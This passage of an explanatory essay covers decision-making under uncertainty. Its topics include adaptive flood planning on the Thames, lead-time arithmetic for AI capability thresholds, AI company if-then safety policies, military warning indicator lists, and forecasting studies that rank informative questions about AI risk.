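| Raise the walls and reserve land for a barrier | 20 | 110 | 160 | 60 |

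*Regret* is how much more an option costs in a given future than the cheapest option would have. Raising the walls is not the cheapest choice in any of the three futures, but its regret is never more than 60 million. It looks like the safest choice for people who cannot agree on how fast the sea will rise.

The answer still depends on which futures the table includes. If the city leaves out the slow rise, building now has no regret and becomes the best choice.

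Analysts can also check how much the odds matter to the choice. If the sea could only rise slowly or fast, building now would be cheaper on average only if the chance of a fast rise were above 57%. Two experts who put that chance at 10% and 40% should therefore make the same choice.

Plans that can change course often do well in these tests, because the city pays for the barrier only if the sea makes it necessary. But the city has to change course in time. Popper describes how this can fail in the Pentagon, where official planning scenarios take so much negotiation that nobody wants to reopen them. Some also fear that a new scenario would threaten one service's programmes and start a fight. A decision date negotiated by several departments could easily become just as hard to change.

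### The Thames flood plan

A plan that changes course needs a rule for when to change. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, which Marjolijn Haasnoot and other researchers in the Netherlands set out in 2013, bases this rule on each measure's *tipping point*, the most change the measure can withstand before it stops working.

A town's sea walls might protect it until the sea has risen 60 centimetres, which could happen in 2055 if the sea rises fast or in 2095 if it rises slowly. If replacing the walls takes 25 years, the town has to decide by 2030 in the first case and by 2070 in the second. Engineers can agree on the 60 centimetres while they disagree about the date, and they can narrow the range of dates by measuring the sea. Planners draw the possible measures as lines on a diagram like an underground map, with stations where the town can change from one measure to another. If the town lets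 developers build on the land that a new barrier would need, it can no longer switch to the barrier.

London has used a plan of this kind to manage flood risk since 2012, with rules for switching between pathways. The Environment Agency calls it a front-runner of the pathways approach in its ten-year monitoring review, *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021). The plan protects about 1.42 million people and £321 billion of residential property, according to the agency's summary page, *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100) monitoring reviews* (2021).

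The agency tracks ten indicators, which range from sea level and river flows to the people and property in the floodplain. On the higher of the climate projections it uses, the water there would stand up to 1.15 metres higher at the end of the century, according to the University of Southampton's *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over decade* (2021). The agency checks the indicators every five years and updates the plan every ten, as it explains in *Taking an adaptive approach*. The first full update came in 2023, and *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* lists what the agency changed:

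| Decision or work | 2012 plan | 2023 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the defences upstream of the Thames Barrier | by 2065 | by 2050 |
| Raise the defences downstream of the barrier | by 2040 | by 2040 |
| Planning time for the downstream work | 5 years | 10 to 15 years |
| Choose how to upgrade or replace the barrier | by 2050 | by 2040 |
| Have the chosen option working | by 2070 | by 2070 |

Little of this change was due to sea-level rise. The rise had accelerated over recent decades, but Climate London's *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023) notes that it was still within what the original plan had expected, so the 2070 date could stay. The upstream date moved because the barrier was being used more often, which suggested that the walls might need raising earlier. The agency moved the decision about the barrier to allow enough time for planning and approval before construction.

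The change in the downstream row is easy to overlook because the deadline is the same in both columns. The planners were roughly right about the water but underestimated how long planning would take. To meet a 2040 deadline, work could start in 2035 if planning took five years, but it has to start between 2025 and 2030 if planning takes ten to fifteen.

The original plan favoured either upgrading the existing barrier or building a new one at Long Reach. By 2023 the costs and benefits of all the options had moved closer together, so the agency reopened the others, including flood storage and a barrier at another site. It will reassess them by 2030. The review also halved the agency's estimate of how much tidal habitat the estuary would lose.

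How long the barrier lasts depends partly on how often it closes. e-mc2.gr's *Before the flood* quotes someone who thinks the barrier could last until 2050 or 2060 if its operators keep closures below 50 a year. To do that, they would have to stop closing it for river floods, forecast tides more accurately and at some point raise the walls in London. Raising the walls upstream therefore gives planners more time to make the larger decision.

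The 2070 date may not last. The agency added a summary of its 15-year monitoring review to its *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* page on 6 August 2026. Eleven days later the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti, in *Новую плотину через Темзу придется построить на 20 лет раньше, пишут СМИ* (2026), relayed a Financial Times report that climate change would require London to have a new barrier 20 years earlier. If that means 20 years before 2070, the barrier has to work by 2050. The 2023 plan allows thirty years between the choice and a working barrier, which would put the decision in 2020, and the twenty years in the original plan would put it in 2030. The agency may be able to shorten the process, but a planner who relied on the 2040 decision date would have only ten years to get a barrier working.

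The Thames plan shows that regular reviews can catch a bad date while there is still time to change it, but one plan cannot show how often this works. It also shows that setting a date does not ensure that anyone acts on it. The agency admits that it cannot do the work alone, because much depends on landowners and local authorities. The plan's advisers wrote to the environment secretary to ask that the plan be given a basis in planning law and long-term funding, according to UK Climate Risk's *TE2100 Advisory Group*.

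### Acting at 12.5 instead of 100

The sea rises slowly enough that a review every ten years is useful. Many measures of AI progress grow exponentially, so the right time to act on them comes surprisingly early.

Suppose a measure of some dangerous ability doubles every four months, the danger level is 100, and the response takes twelve months. The measure doubles three times during the response, so a government has to decide by the time it reaches 12.5. A government that waits until the measure reaches 50, half the danger level, has only four months left.

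If the danger level is *L*, the response takes *T* months and the measure doubles every *d* months, planners need to act when the measure reaches *L* × 2^(−*T*/*d*). The next table shows what happens if planners act at 12.5 because they believe the doubling time is four months, but the true figure is different.

| True doubling time | Level at which they should have acted | Months from 12.5 to 100 | Level when the response is ready |
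|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6.25 | 9 | 200 |
| 4 months | 12.5 | 12 | 100 |
| 5 months | 18.9 | 15 | 66 |
| 6 months | 25 | 18 | 50 |
| 8 months | 35.4 | 24 | 35 |

A one-month error in the doubling time changes the correct level by roughly half in either direction. The error in time is smaller. If the measure doubles in three months instead of four, the planners have three quarters of the time they expected.

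The doubling time is uncertain. In 2025 researchers at METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, found that the length of software tasks AI could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but about every four months in the latest part of that period. Suppose the danger level is a task that takes a person 160 hours, about a month of work, and the response takes a year. The government should then act when AI can do 49-hour tasks on the seven-month trend, or 20-hour tasks on the four-month trend.

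Testing also takes time. If testers measure the ability every three months and take a month to report, the trigger has to allow for sixteen months instead of twelve, which lowers it from 12.5 to 6.25.

For a measure that grows this fast, an error in the danger level can matter less than an error in the response time. If the true danger level is 50 instead of 100, planners who act at 12.5 lose one doubling, which is four months. If the response takes 24 months instead of 12, they lose a full year. Debates about AI thresholds focus more on where the danger line should be than on how long safeguards take to build, and the build time probably deserves more attention than it gets. The Thames planners also had to correct their lead times.

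The calculation assumes that the measure rises smoothly. If a single new model takes it from 5 to 40, the trigger at 12.5 gives no useful warning. The best protection against such a jump is a shorter response. Suppose eight of the twelve months go on cheap preparation, such as drafting legal powers and training staff, and the last four go on the expensive part. A government that prepares in advance needs only four months' warning and can wait until the measure reaches 50 to start the expensive part.

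Sarma and colleagues make a similar distinction about jobs. They think governments can wait to see effects on employment before launching large programmes to help workers, since the disruption may take years to unfold. But unemployment insurance and retraining capacity take years of legislative and administrative work, so governments have to build them beforehand. They also concede that if AI quickly automated a large share of office work, retraining might not be enough, because new jobs might not appear in time.

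They want security measures to be timed differently, because a model that can help someone design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, even if nobody has released it. Governments would therefore need access to the strongest models before release, and staff who can test them.

### Thresholds in AI companies' safety policies

Leading AI companies have written this reasoning into their policies. In an *if-then commitment*, a term that the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky helped to popularise in 2024, a company names a dangerous ability in advance and states which safeguards it will need by the time a model has that ability. The company promises to delay the model if the safeguards aren't ready. Anthropic published the first well-known policy of this kind in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed.

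Anthropic's first version allowed for lead time. Its warning tests were meant to trigger while a model was still a factor of six below the danger level in *effective compute*, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, that margin lasts about nine months. Anthropic also planned to test at least every three months, so in the worst case a model could cross the warning line just after one test and be caught by the next, with about six months left. That is probably enough time to tighten the filters on a chatbot, but it may not be enough to protect a model from a foreign intelligence service, which could require new buildings and staff.

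In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against misuse for biological and other weapons, because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold that required them, though it had not established this. Since the safeguards were ready at release, the company must have started on them before it knew that it needed them.

Sarma and colleagues, however, are cautious about "trip wires" because past AI milestones had little effect on policy. They argue that it is hard to specify a threshold in advance, that people dispute what it means once a system has crossed it, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee. They would rather use indicators to structure regular assessment and give people a shared vocabulary.

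Nobody had promised to do anything when an AI system passed a bar exam or saturated a benchmark, so these events were signposts at most. They show that impressive results do not produce policy on their own, but they are weak evidence about thresholds that somebody is obliged to act on. The Claude Opus 4 case suggests that such a threshold can work even when the test results are unclear.

The caution about fixed responses is more convincing. A government that had decided in 2023 exactly what to do when AI could write a virus would probably have chosen some of the wrong measures. But a military decision point commits the commander only to deciding, and an AI trigger can commit a government in the same way. A law could require a minister to choose within 60 days of a certain test result and to publish the reasons, without saying what the choice must be. Sarma and colleagues themselves recommend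 something similar when they ask for explicit reassessment triggers, such as the point at which AI systems can complete software projects of several weeks on their own.

The harder problem is that a company can release itself from its own promise. In the third version of its policy, published in February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to stop unilaterally if its safeguards fell short. It now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. OpenAI's 2025 policy lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

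A company has some reason to make these changes, since pausing alone gives up its position and may not make the world much safer if a less careful rival carries on. But the if-then commitment was supposed to settle the question before the pressure arrived. If a company can revise its threshold once a rival gets ahead, it is most likely to do so in a close race, when the public would most want the threshold to hold.

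Governments have begun to attach legal duties to these policies. Under a California law that took effect in January 2026, large AI developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A developer may still change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law makes it harder for a developer to quietly ignore a threshold, but a developer about to cross one can still change it.

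## Which signposts show which future is arriving?

A government that knows the latest date it can make a decision still has to work out, before then, which future it is heading for. Intelligence services have studied this problem since the late 1940s. After a series of Soviet threats, above all the blockade of Berlin, American analysts began to list what a hostile country would probably do before it started a war. They called this an *indicator list*, and they called evidence that something on the list was happening an *indication*. Cynthia Grabo, who did this work for the American government for about thirty years, traces its origins in *Warning Intelligence* (1987).

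### How an indicator list works

Grabo's *Anticipating Surprise* (2002), a shortened version of a classified textbook from the 1970s, describes three sources for a list of warning signs. The first is logic and history, since any army has to supply its troops, move or alert them, and order the attack. The second is knowledge of a particular country's military doctrine, which adds detail. The third is a record of how that country behaved in a recent crisis, which is just as valuable but less often available. Analysts prefer a crisis that ended in war, because then nobody doubts that the preparations were real. American analysts refined their Soviet lists after the invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968.

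The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer*, a handbook of analytic methods, includes a general version called "indicators or signposts of change", which works for any set of rival scenarios. In practice, analysts do roughly this:

1. Write down the rival scenarios.
2. For each one, list the events, statements and activities they would expect to see.
3. Strike out whatever they would expect to see under all of them.
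4. Check the remaining signs regularly.

The primer then has analysts favour the scenario with the most observed signs. This rule is weak because it gives every sign the same weight. Grabo writes that ticking items off a list "has never produced warning, and it never will". Even a major mobilisation involves only a fraction of the items on a full list, and collectors see only some of those. Grabo thinks compiling the list may be the most useful part, because analysts have to study in detail what the other side would do.

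### What a sign is worth

Suppose analysts put the chance that a country will invade its neighbour at 25%. Soldiers gather near the border before 80% of invasions, but they also gather in 60% of crises that end peacefully, because governments hold exercises and make threats.

Of 400 hypothetical crises of this kind, 100 end in invasion, and soldiers gather in 80 of those. Soldiers also gather in 180 of the other 300. So soldiers gather in 260 crises, and 80 of those end in invasion. Seeing soldiers gather at the border therefore raises the chance of invasion from 25% to only about 31%.

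Blood supplies are a much better sign. If armies send blood to hospitals near the border before 80% of invasions and in only 10% of other crises, analysts will see these shipments in 80 of the crises that end in invasion and 30 of those that don't. When analysts see a shipment, the chance of invasion rises to 80 in 110, or 73%. Both signs are equally common before invasions, and blood shipments are the better sign only because they are rarer in other crises.

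A sign's *diagnosticity* is how well it separates one scenario from another. Analysts can measure it by dividing the chance of seeing the sign if a scenario is true by the chance of seeing it if that scenario is false. The ratio is 1.3 for the soldiers and 8 for the blood. Multiplying the starting odds by the ratio gives the new odds, so odds of 1 to 3 become 8 to 3 when the blood arrives. The table adds two more signs with invented figures.

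| Sign | Seen if invasion is coming | Seen otherwise | Chance of invasion if seen | Chance if not seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry speeches about the neighbour | 70% | 70% | 25% | 25% |
| Soldiers gather near the border | 80% | 60% | 31% | 14% |
| Blood supplies go to the border | 80% | 10% | 73% | 7% |
| A spy reports the order to attack | 10% | 1% | 77% | 23% |

Analysts should remove the speeches from the list but keep the spy's report, even though it will probably never come. Grabo also advises against leaving a sign off the list just because analysts are unlikely to detect it. But failing to detect such a sign should give them almost no reassurance.

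Weak signs can add up, but only if they are independent. It would take more than seven signs as weak as the soldiers to match the blood supplies. Ten such signs, if independent, would raise the chance from 25% to 86%. If all ten were effects of one large exercise, they would count as no more than one sign, and the chance would be 31%.

People who agree completely about a sign can still end up with very different probability estimates. An official who started at 2% instead of 25% would reach only 14% after hearing about the blood. This helps explain why good warnings fail to persuade.

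### China's entry into the Korean War

North Korea's invasion of the South in June 1950 caught American intelligence agencies largely by surprise. Within weeks they had set up an interagency group, soon known as the Watch Committee, to review warning signs every week. The committee then had to judge whether China would enter the war.

Chinese armies had been gathering in Manchuria for months. On 3 October Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier, told the Indian ambassador that China would intervene if American troops entered North Korea. American troops entered, and in late October Chinese soldiers attacked South Korean and American units, which captured some of the attackers. In early November the Chinese pulled back and the front went quiet. General Douglas MacArthur launched an offensive on 24 November that was meant to end the war. The next day a far larger Chinese force attacked and drove the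 United Nations troops out of North Korea.

According to Grabo, analysts who worked from indications correctly forecast both the North Korean attack and the Chinese intervention. When this came up at a meeting years later, a newcomer to intelligence said the analysts couldn't have done a very good job, because nobody had believed them.

The list worked here and the analysts read it correctly, but their superiors read the same signs differently, and the response failed as a result. The early signs had innocent explanations. China would have put armies in Manchuria just to guard its border, and it would have sent a threat even if it was bluffing. The prisoners were much harder to explain away, but Americans estimated that tens of thousands of Chinese troops were in Korea when hundreds of thousands had crossed. The quiet in November also seemed reassuring, though Grabo warns that a lull before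 an attack is not unusual.

Two correct forecasts are not enough to judge the method, though. Analysts who forecast a war every month would also have been right both times, so a fair record must include false alarms.

National Intelligence University (2024) treats warning as communication that should prompt and enable a response. By that standard, the warning about China failed even though the forecast was right. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) argues more generally against sorting warnings into successes and failures. Analysts also hold back warnings for fear of crying wolf, being wrong, breaking with the group or annoying their superiors, according to a CIA paper on strategic surprise.

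Those fears are reasonable, because timing is hard to judge. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia on 20–21 August 1968 had moved to its border on 7–8 May. One regiment reportedly received ammunition on 9 May and then had to give it back. An analyst who had predicted an invasion that week would have looked wrong for more than three months. In Hungary in 1956, by contrast, the Soviet army completed its preparations within a few days. Agencies used to sort indicators into long-range and short-range, but Grabo reports that most stopped because it misled people.

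### Tests of structured techniques

Indicator lists belong to a family of methods called *structured analytic techniques*. After the September 11 attacks and the errors that preceded the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a 2004 law required American intelligence agencies to use such techniques. In 2016, RAND's *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* found that the agencies had made little effort to learn whether the techniques improved analysis. In its small sample of intelligence reports, the minority that used the techniques covered a broader range of outcomes than the rest. But careful analysts may simply be more likely to choose structured techniques, and the reasoning in some of those reports was hard to follow.

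Controlled tests of indicator lists are hard to find. Researchers have mostly tested a related method, *analysis of competing hypotheses* (ACH), which also discards evidence that fits every hypothesis. An analyst draws a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, and rates how well each item fits each hypothesis. The analyst then adds up only the evidence *against* each hypothesis and favors the one with the least against it.

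This can give strange results. If four items strongly support one hypothesis and a fifth strongly contradicts it, that hypothesis loses to a rival with almost no support and one mild contradiction. The blood supplies calculation avoids this problem because it counts a sign that strongly favours a hypothesis as much as one that strongly undermines it.

Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, tested ACH on 50 British analysts. The analysts had to say which of four fictional tribes a detained person came from. They knew the size of each tribe, twelve clues such as language and age, and how common each clue was in each tribe. A randomly chosen half had just been trained in ACH and had to use it.

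The analysts who used ACH were much better at recognising useful clues. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with a mathematical measure of usefulness, against 0.17 for the others. But their final probabilities were no more accurate. They were off by an average of 26 percentage points, compared with 21 for the analysts without the training, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Random numbers would have been off by 33. Both groups also gave the four tribes probabilities that added up to far more than 100%, with an average total of 177% with ACH and 154% without.

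Adjusting each analyst's figures so that they added up to 100% helped more than the training did, reducing the average error by 35%. Averaging the adjusted figures of all 50 analysts brought the total reduction to 61%.

The comparison between trained and untrained analysts was probably less clean than it sounds. In *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) found that four out of five of the same untrained analysts had drawn a matrix anyway, and most of the trained ones had ignored the rule about counting only contradictions. The analysts were also fairly new, averaging about 14 months' experience, and the researchers gave them likelihoods that they would have had to estimate in real work.

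Still, the experiment suggests that analysts should judge how likely each sign is under each scenario and let a formula combine these judgments. Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026) make a compatible proposal in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, to add probability forecasting to the existing techniques without replacing them.

### Five signposts for AI

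Sarma and colleagues recommend that officials follow five areas of AI development, and they match each area to a dispute among experts. The table is a condensed version of theirs, which describes the situation in early 2026.

| Area | Dispute it bears on | Position in early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence (reasoning on unfamiliar problems) | Can current methods reach genuine reasoning? | Expert level on some tests, well below it on ARC-AGI-2 and FrontierMath |
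| Automation of AI research | Could it shorten the path to more advanced AI? | Large gains in programming, but humans direct the research |
| Economic utility | How far do economic effects lag behind abilities? | Some workers are more productive, but national statistics show nothing yet |
| Investment in computing | Do returns diminish at extreme scale? | Large training runs cost $100 million to $1 billion |
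| Sensitive capabilities, such as hacking and biology | When does knowledge become the ability to carry out an operation? | Broad knowledge, limited ability to act alone |

Planners still have to ask whether the two sides of each dispute expect different readings. This is harder than it was for Grabo's analysts because no country has yet seen AGI arrive, so there is no record of what comes before it. Any figure like the 80% and 10% above would be a guess.

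**Reasoning.** The usual signpost is a score on a *benchmark*, a standard set of test questions. Benchmarks become less useful through *saturation*, when models score too close together for the test to distinguish them, and *contamination*, when test questions get into the training data. MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, is now saturated. When it appeared in 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 43% and human experts about 90%. By 2023 GPT-4 had reached 86.4%, and many later models score in the high 80s. MMLU may also be contaminated. Sarma and colleagues cite research in which GPT-4 could fill in a missing MMLU answer option 57% of the time, which suggests that it had seen the questions before.

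Companies can also influence the tests. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only when OpenAI announced its results. Meta entered a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in a public ranking but released a substantially different version.

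Rising benchmark scores are weak evidence by themselves. People who believe that current methods can reason expect them, and so do sceptics who believe that companies train their models to pass tests. A benchmark helps decide between the two views only when the sceptics expect its scores to stall.

The ARC-AGI puzzles come closer to this. The AI researcher François Chollet designed them in 2019 to resist memorisation, so people who think models only memorise should have expected low scores. By 20 February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored roughly 85% on the harder second version, ARC-AGI-2, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 roughly 70%. These scores count against the sceptics and fit badly with the "well below" in the table. But Sarma and colleagues think it is still unclear whether the models reason better or have adapted to the structure of the puzzles, so even this benchmark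 does not fully distinguish the two views.

Tests that replace their questions every month, which Sarma and colleagues consider promising, would reduce contamination. Unsolved math problems would reduce it further, because nobody has a solution that could leak into the training data. Computers can also check many of the proofs.

**Economic effects.** National statistics showed no effect from AI in early 2026. This would not surprise people who expect AI to spread slowly, or many who expect sudden change, since they think the effects will come late and all at once. A surge in productivity would therefore be strong evidence about which future is arriving, while the lack of one is weak evidence.

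Total growth is even harder to interpret, because spending on data centres raises it whether or not anybody finds a good use for them. Sarma and colleagues also suggest watching how deeply firms adopt AI after their first pilot projects. This is probably a better signpost, because it should change before the national statistics do and because people who expect AI to spread slowly would not predict that many firms will get far beyond a pilot within a year or two.

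**Hacking.** Scores on hacking tests depend partly on the developer's choices. For example, a company could leave material about cyberattacks out of a model's training data, and an outsider who saw only the lower score would underestimate what the company could build.

A high score also doesn't show whether attackers or defenders gain more, since both look for the same flaws. Sarma and colleagues think officials should care about this balance, and figures from outside the laboratory, such as the number of software flaws that attackers exploit, would help more here. The percentage of known flaws exploited could mislead, because if AI doubled the number of known flaws and the percentage stayed the same, attackers would be exploiting twice as many.

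Secrecy also limits how useful this signpost is. Sarma and colleagues want government agencies to assess the results, and an agency may not publish findings that could help an attacker.

Sarma and colleagues call investment a robust signal, meaning that it is consistent, not that it predicts a date for AGI. Investors would spend heavily if AGI were near, but also in a bubble. A better signpost is whether abilities keep improving as computing power grows.

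If AI abilities start to improve faster than their past trend, automated research could be speeding up progress, or companies could be making their training runs larger and still gaining from the extra computing power. The pace of progress alone therefore cannot settle either dispute.

The direct signpost is the share of AI research that AI systems do. Sarma and colleagues call AI's acceleration of AI research the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains, so their trigger for rethinking long timelines uses this share. But if AI did half of the work instantly and the other half took as long as before, research would go only twice as fast, and someone who expects gradual progress could accept that without changing their mind. The two camps disagree more about the remaining work, especially choosing what to investigate and waiting for experiments to run on scarce chips. How often AI systems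 propose research directions that turn out well would therefore be a better signpost than how much code they write, though it is harder to measure.

Outsiders can see very little of this. Sarma and colleagues cite a document Anthropic published about its own model, Claude Opus 4.6, for the large programming gains in the table. They think outsiders' estimates of the automated share, based on indirect signs, would be far less reliable than the companies' own.

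The companies could measure this themselves, but Sarma and colleagues note that each may hesitate to share its figures while competitors and regulators are watching. They suggest a common format and an industry-wide agreement. The companies would also need to report computing power. If abilities rose faster than the trend while computing power grew at its usual rate, automated research would be a much more likely explanation than scale.

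## Can branch points be ranked with numbers?

A map of the future soon has more signposts and branch points than anyone has time to follow. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, has tried to identify the important ones numerically. Its researchers estimated how much the answer to each question would change a forecast about a bigger question, and ranked the questions by the size of that change.

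### Asking experts what would change their minds

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes work that FRI did between May 2022 and October 2023. The researchers interviewed 24 people for about an hour each. Three were *superforecasters*, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions, and the other 21 were experts on AI or on threats to human survival.

Each person first gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000. The interviewer then asked which event, with at least a 10% chance of happening by a nearer date (usually 2030), would raise this probability the most. The person chose the best candidate, gave a new probability of extinction if it happened, and repeated the exercise for two later dates. The result is a *conditional tree*, a diagram of possible events with an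 updated probability after each one. Interviewers found that people tended to suggest dramatic, unlikely events over less dramatic but more likely ones.

Most of the answers were too vague to forecast, so FRI's staff rewrote them as 75 precise questions. For example, one expert had imagined AI shutting many people out of some important part of their lives. The staff turned this into the question of whether, by 2030, AI systems in some country will have done at least one of several measurable things, such as keeping 5% of adults from voting in a national election.

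Eight superforecasters rated all 75 questions, spending about a minute on each. They then spent around 20 minutes on each question that remained. The final ratings covered 13 questions from the interviews and ten popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold.

### How the score works

The score needs a probability for the outcome, a probability for the indicator event, and the probability of the outcome if the indicator occurs. Suppose a forecaster puts the outcome at 10%, the indicator at 20%, and the outcome at 30% if the indicator occurs. The probability of the outcome if the indicator doesn't occur must then be 5%, because 20% of 30% plus 80% of 5% is 10%.

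The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* measures how far an updated probability *q* has moved from the current probability *p*:

D(*q*, *p*) = *q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

The value of information is the average of this quantity over the possible answers, weighted by how likely each answer is:

1. If the indicator occurs, the divergence is 0.3 ln(0.3/0.1) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.9), which is 0.154.
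2. If it doesn't, the divergence is 0.05 ln(0.05/0.1) + 0.95 ln(0.95/0.9), which is 0.017.
3. The weighted average is 0.2 × 0.154 + 0.8 × 0.017, or about 0.044 *nats*, the unit that goes with natural logarithms.

Learning the outcome itself would remove all the uncertainty in the current forecast. That uncertainty is the forecast's *entropy*, −0.1 ln 0.1 − 0.9 ln 0.9, or 0.325 nats. The forecaster can expect the indicator to remove 0.044 nats, which is 13.6% of the total.

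The average weights each answer by its probability, so shocking events often score poorly. An event with a 1% chance that would raise the outcome's probability from 10% to 90% scores only 5.5%, because it probably won't happen, and the forecaster learns almost nothing if it doesn't.

McCaslin and colleagues rank questions by the percentage because the two groups in their study started far apart. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction at 0.25% on average, and a group of 11 worried experts put it at about 17%. A starting estimate of 0.1% has an entropy of 0.008 nats, and one of 17% has 0.456. Without dividing by this entropy, even the best possible question would look negligible to a sceptic.

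### What the forecasters rated highly

The table lists the superforecasters' five highest-rated questions. The last column shows the average factor by which the chance of extinction would rise if the event happened.

| Event | By | Share of maximum | Chance of event | Rise in extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and experts find the global response ineffective | 2050 | 6.34% | 6% | 23 times |
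| AI systems cut many people off from money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 2030 | 3.55% | 16% | 13 times |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.68% | 33% | 2.5 times |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI system because it seeks power | 2050 | 1.59% | 38% | 2.4 times |
| Experts judge that an extinction-level pathogen is possible and will be fairly cheap to make | 2030 | 1.37% | 39% | 1.9 times |

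The best of the ten platform questions scored 0.28%. Among questions that resolve by 2030, interview questions were on average nine times as informative as platform questions (p = .025). If the two kinds were equally informative, a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in forty. For later dates, interview questions were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .10).

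One superforecaster had a large effect on the averages. They thought there was a 0.5% chance that AI systems would cut people off as in the second row, but if that happened, they would raise their chance of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. This rating scored 25% of the maximum. Without it, the question's average would fall from 3.55% to about 0.5%, and the interview questions for 2030 would be about six times as informative as the platform questions instead of nine. Because scores are percentages of the maximum, this rating also scored higher than the worked example, even though the forecaster expected to learn 0.002 nats, less than a twentieth of the worked example's 0.044.

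The comparison also favoured the interview questions. The researchers had screened them for informativeness, partly with ratings from the same eight people, but chose the platform questions for their popularity. They had collected 265 platform questions, and the same screening would probably have found some more informative ones. So the study shows that looking for informative questions works better than taking popular ones, but it doesn't show how much the interviews contributed.

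The order of the questions is much less certain than the gap between the two sets, because no difference between individual questions was significant. The one-minute screening had eliminated the question that later came top, and the researchers happened to put it back for a follow-up survey. By early 2024, two superforecasters had also raised their estimates of extinction risk, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%, which raised the group's average to 0.94%.

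The ranking also depends on whose beliefs go into it. The experts' top question was whether the world would still lack aligned AGI, meaning AGI that reliably does what people intend, by 2070. It scored 14.7% with the experts and 0.37% with the superforecasters. The pathogen question ranked fourth of 13 for the superforecasters and twelfth for the experts. FRI also calculates a *value of discrimination*, which is how much an answer would be likely to narrow the gap between two people's beliefs. It can be negative if the two expect to disagree more once they know the answer.

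McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that they had few participants and recruited only worried experts and sceptical superforecasters, so they couldn't separate the effect of forecasting skill from that of prior opinion. Research on forecasters has mostly covered events within two years, and there is little evidence that people can make accurate conditional forecasts. Several of the superforecasters at first gave logically impossible answers, rating extinction caused by AI together with some other event as more likely than extinction caused by AI alone. The questions begin to resolve in 2030, and FRI could then check whether people change their minds by as much as they said they would.

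### Measuring value from market prices

*CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) measures how prediction markets move when a related question resolves, instead of relying on what people say they would think. The researchers took 293 questions from the betting site Polymarket, such as whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre would be returned by the end of the year. For each one, eight AI models had to propose a *crux*, a smaller question that would resolve within a given 30 days and change people's beliefs about the larger one. Another AI model determined when and how each crux resolved. The researchers then compared the larger question's average market price in the 24 hours before the crux resolved with its average in the 24 hours after.

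A single crux can't be scored fairly, because nobody sees how the market would have moved had the answer been different. The average over many cruxes is still a sound estimate, because likely answers occur more often than unlikely ones, which matches the greater weight the formula gives them.

Only three models did significantly better than picking a random moment in the 30 days. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, averaging 0.016 *bits*, the same quantity with logarithms to base 2. Picking a random moment scored 0.007, and picking the best moment in hindsight scored 0.129. The worked example above comes to 0.064 bits. Scores closely tracked the models' general ability, so the stronger models released since would probably do better. Dai and colleagues had trouble testing the latest models because their training data may include the outcomes of old questions.

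The Louvre question shows how much a crux's wording can affect its score. Claude's crux was whether the police would identify or arrest a suspect, while DeepSeek-V3.1's required a suspect to be both arrested and charged. The police arrested two people on 25 October, the market moved, and Claude's crux scored 0.135 bits. The charges came four days later, after the price had adjusted, so DeepSeek's scored 0.002 bits. Similarly, a government trigger that requires official confirmation may fire after everyone has already drawn the conclusion.

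But a crux that moves the market a lot isn't always useful. Many of GPT-5.4's high-scoring cruxes were about public announcements, and telling other AI forecasters how those cruxes resolved barely improved their predictions. By contrast, learning how Claude's cruxes resolved improved the same forecasters' average Brier score from 0.198 to 0.176. Other news on the same day can also move a price. The method needs actively traded markets on questions that will resolve soon, so it cannot replace the superforecasters' judgement about 2100.

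AI models may still greatly reduce the labour that conditional trees require, which McCaslin and colleagues identify as their main drawback. Molly Hickman's *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization* (2025) describes a small contest in 2023 where people rated cruxes without knowing who had written them. On average, they found cruxes from a specially trained version of GPT-3.5 more informative than those from people in the room. The blogger Scott Alexander reports that the best AI forecasters now match or beat top humans on ordinary questions, but in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) he puts conditional forecasts first among the remaining challenges.

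Hickman also thinks the exercise is useful apart from the ranking. An expert might say offhand that an outcome has a 10% chance, then estimate that a certain crux has a 40% chance of occurring and that the outcome would be 25% likely if it did and 5% likely if it didn't. The later estimates imply a 13% chance, not 10%. FRI's survey asked people to fix such inconsistencies. Hickman treats them as information, reasoning that a question that changes someone's mind just by being asked is probably a good one.

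### Why a conditional forecast is not advice

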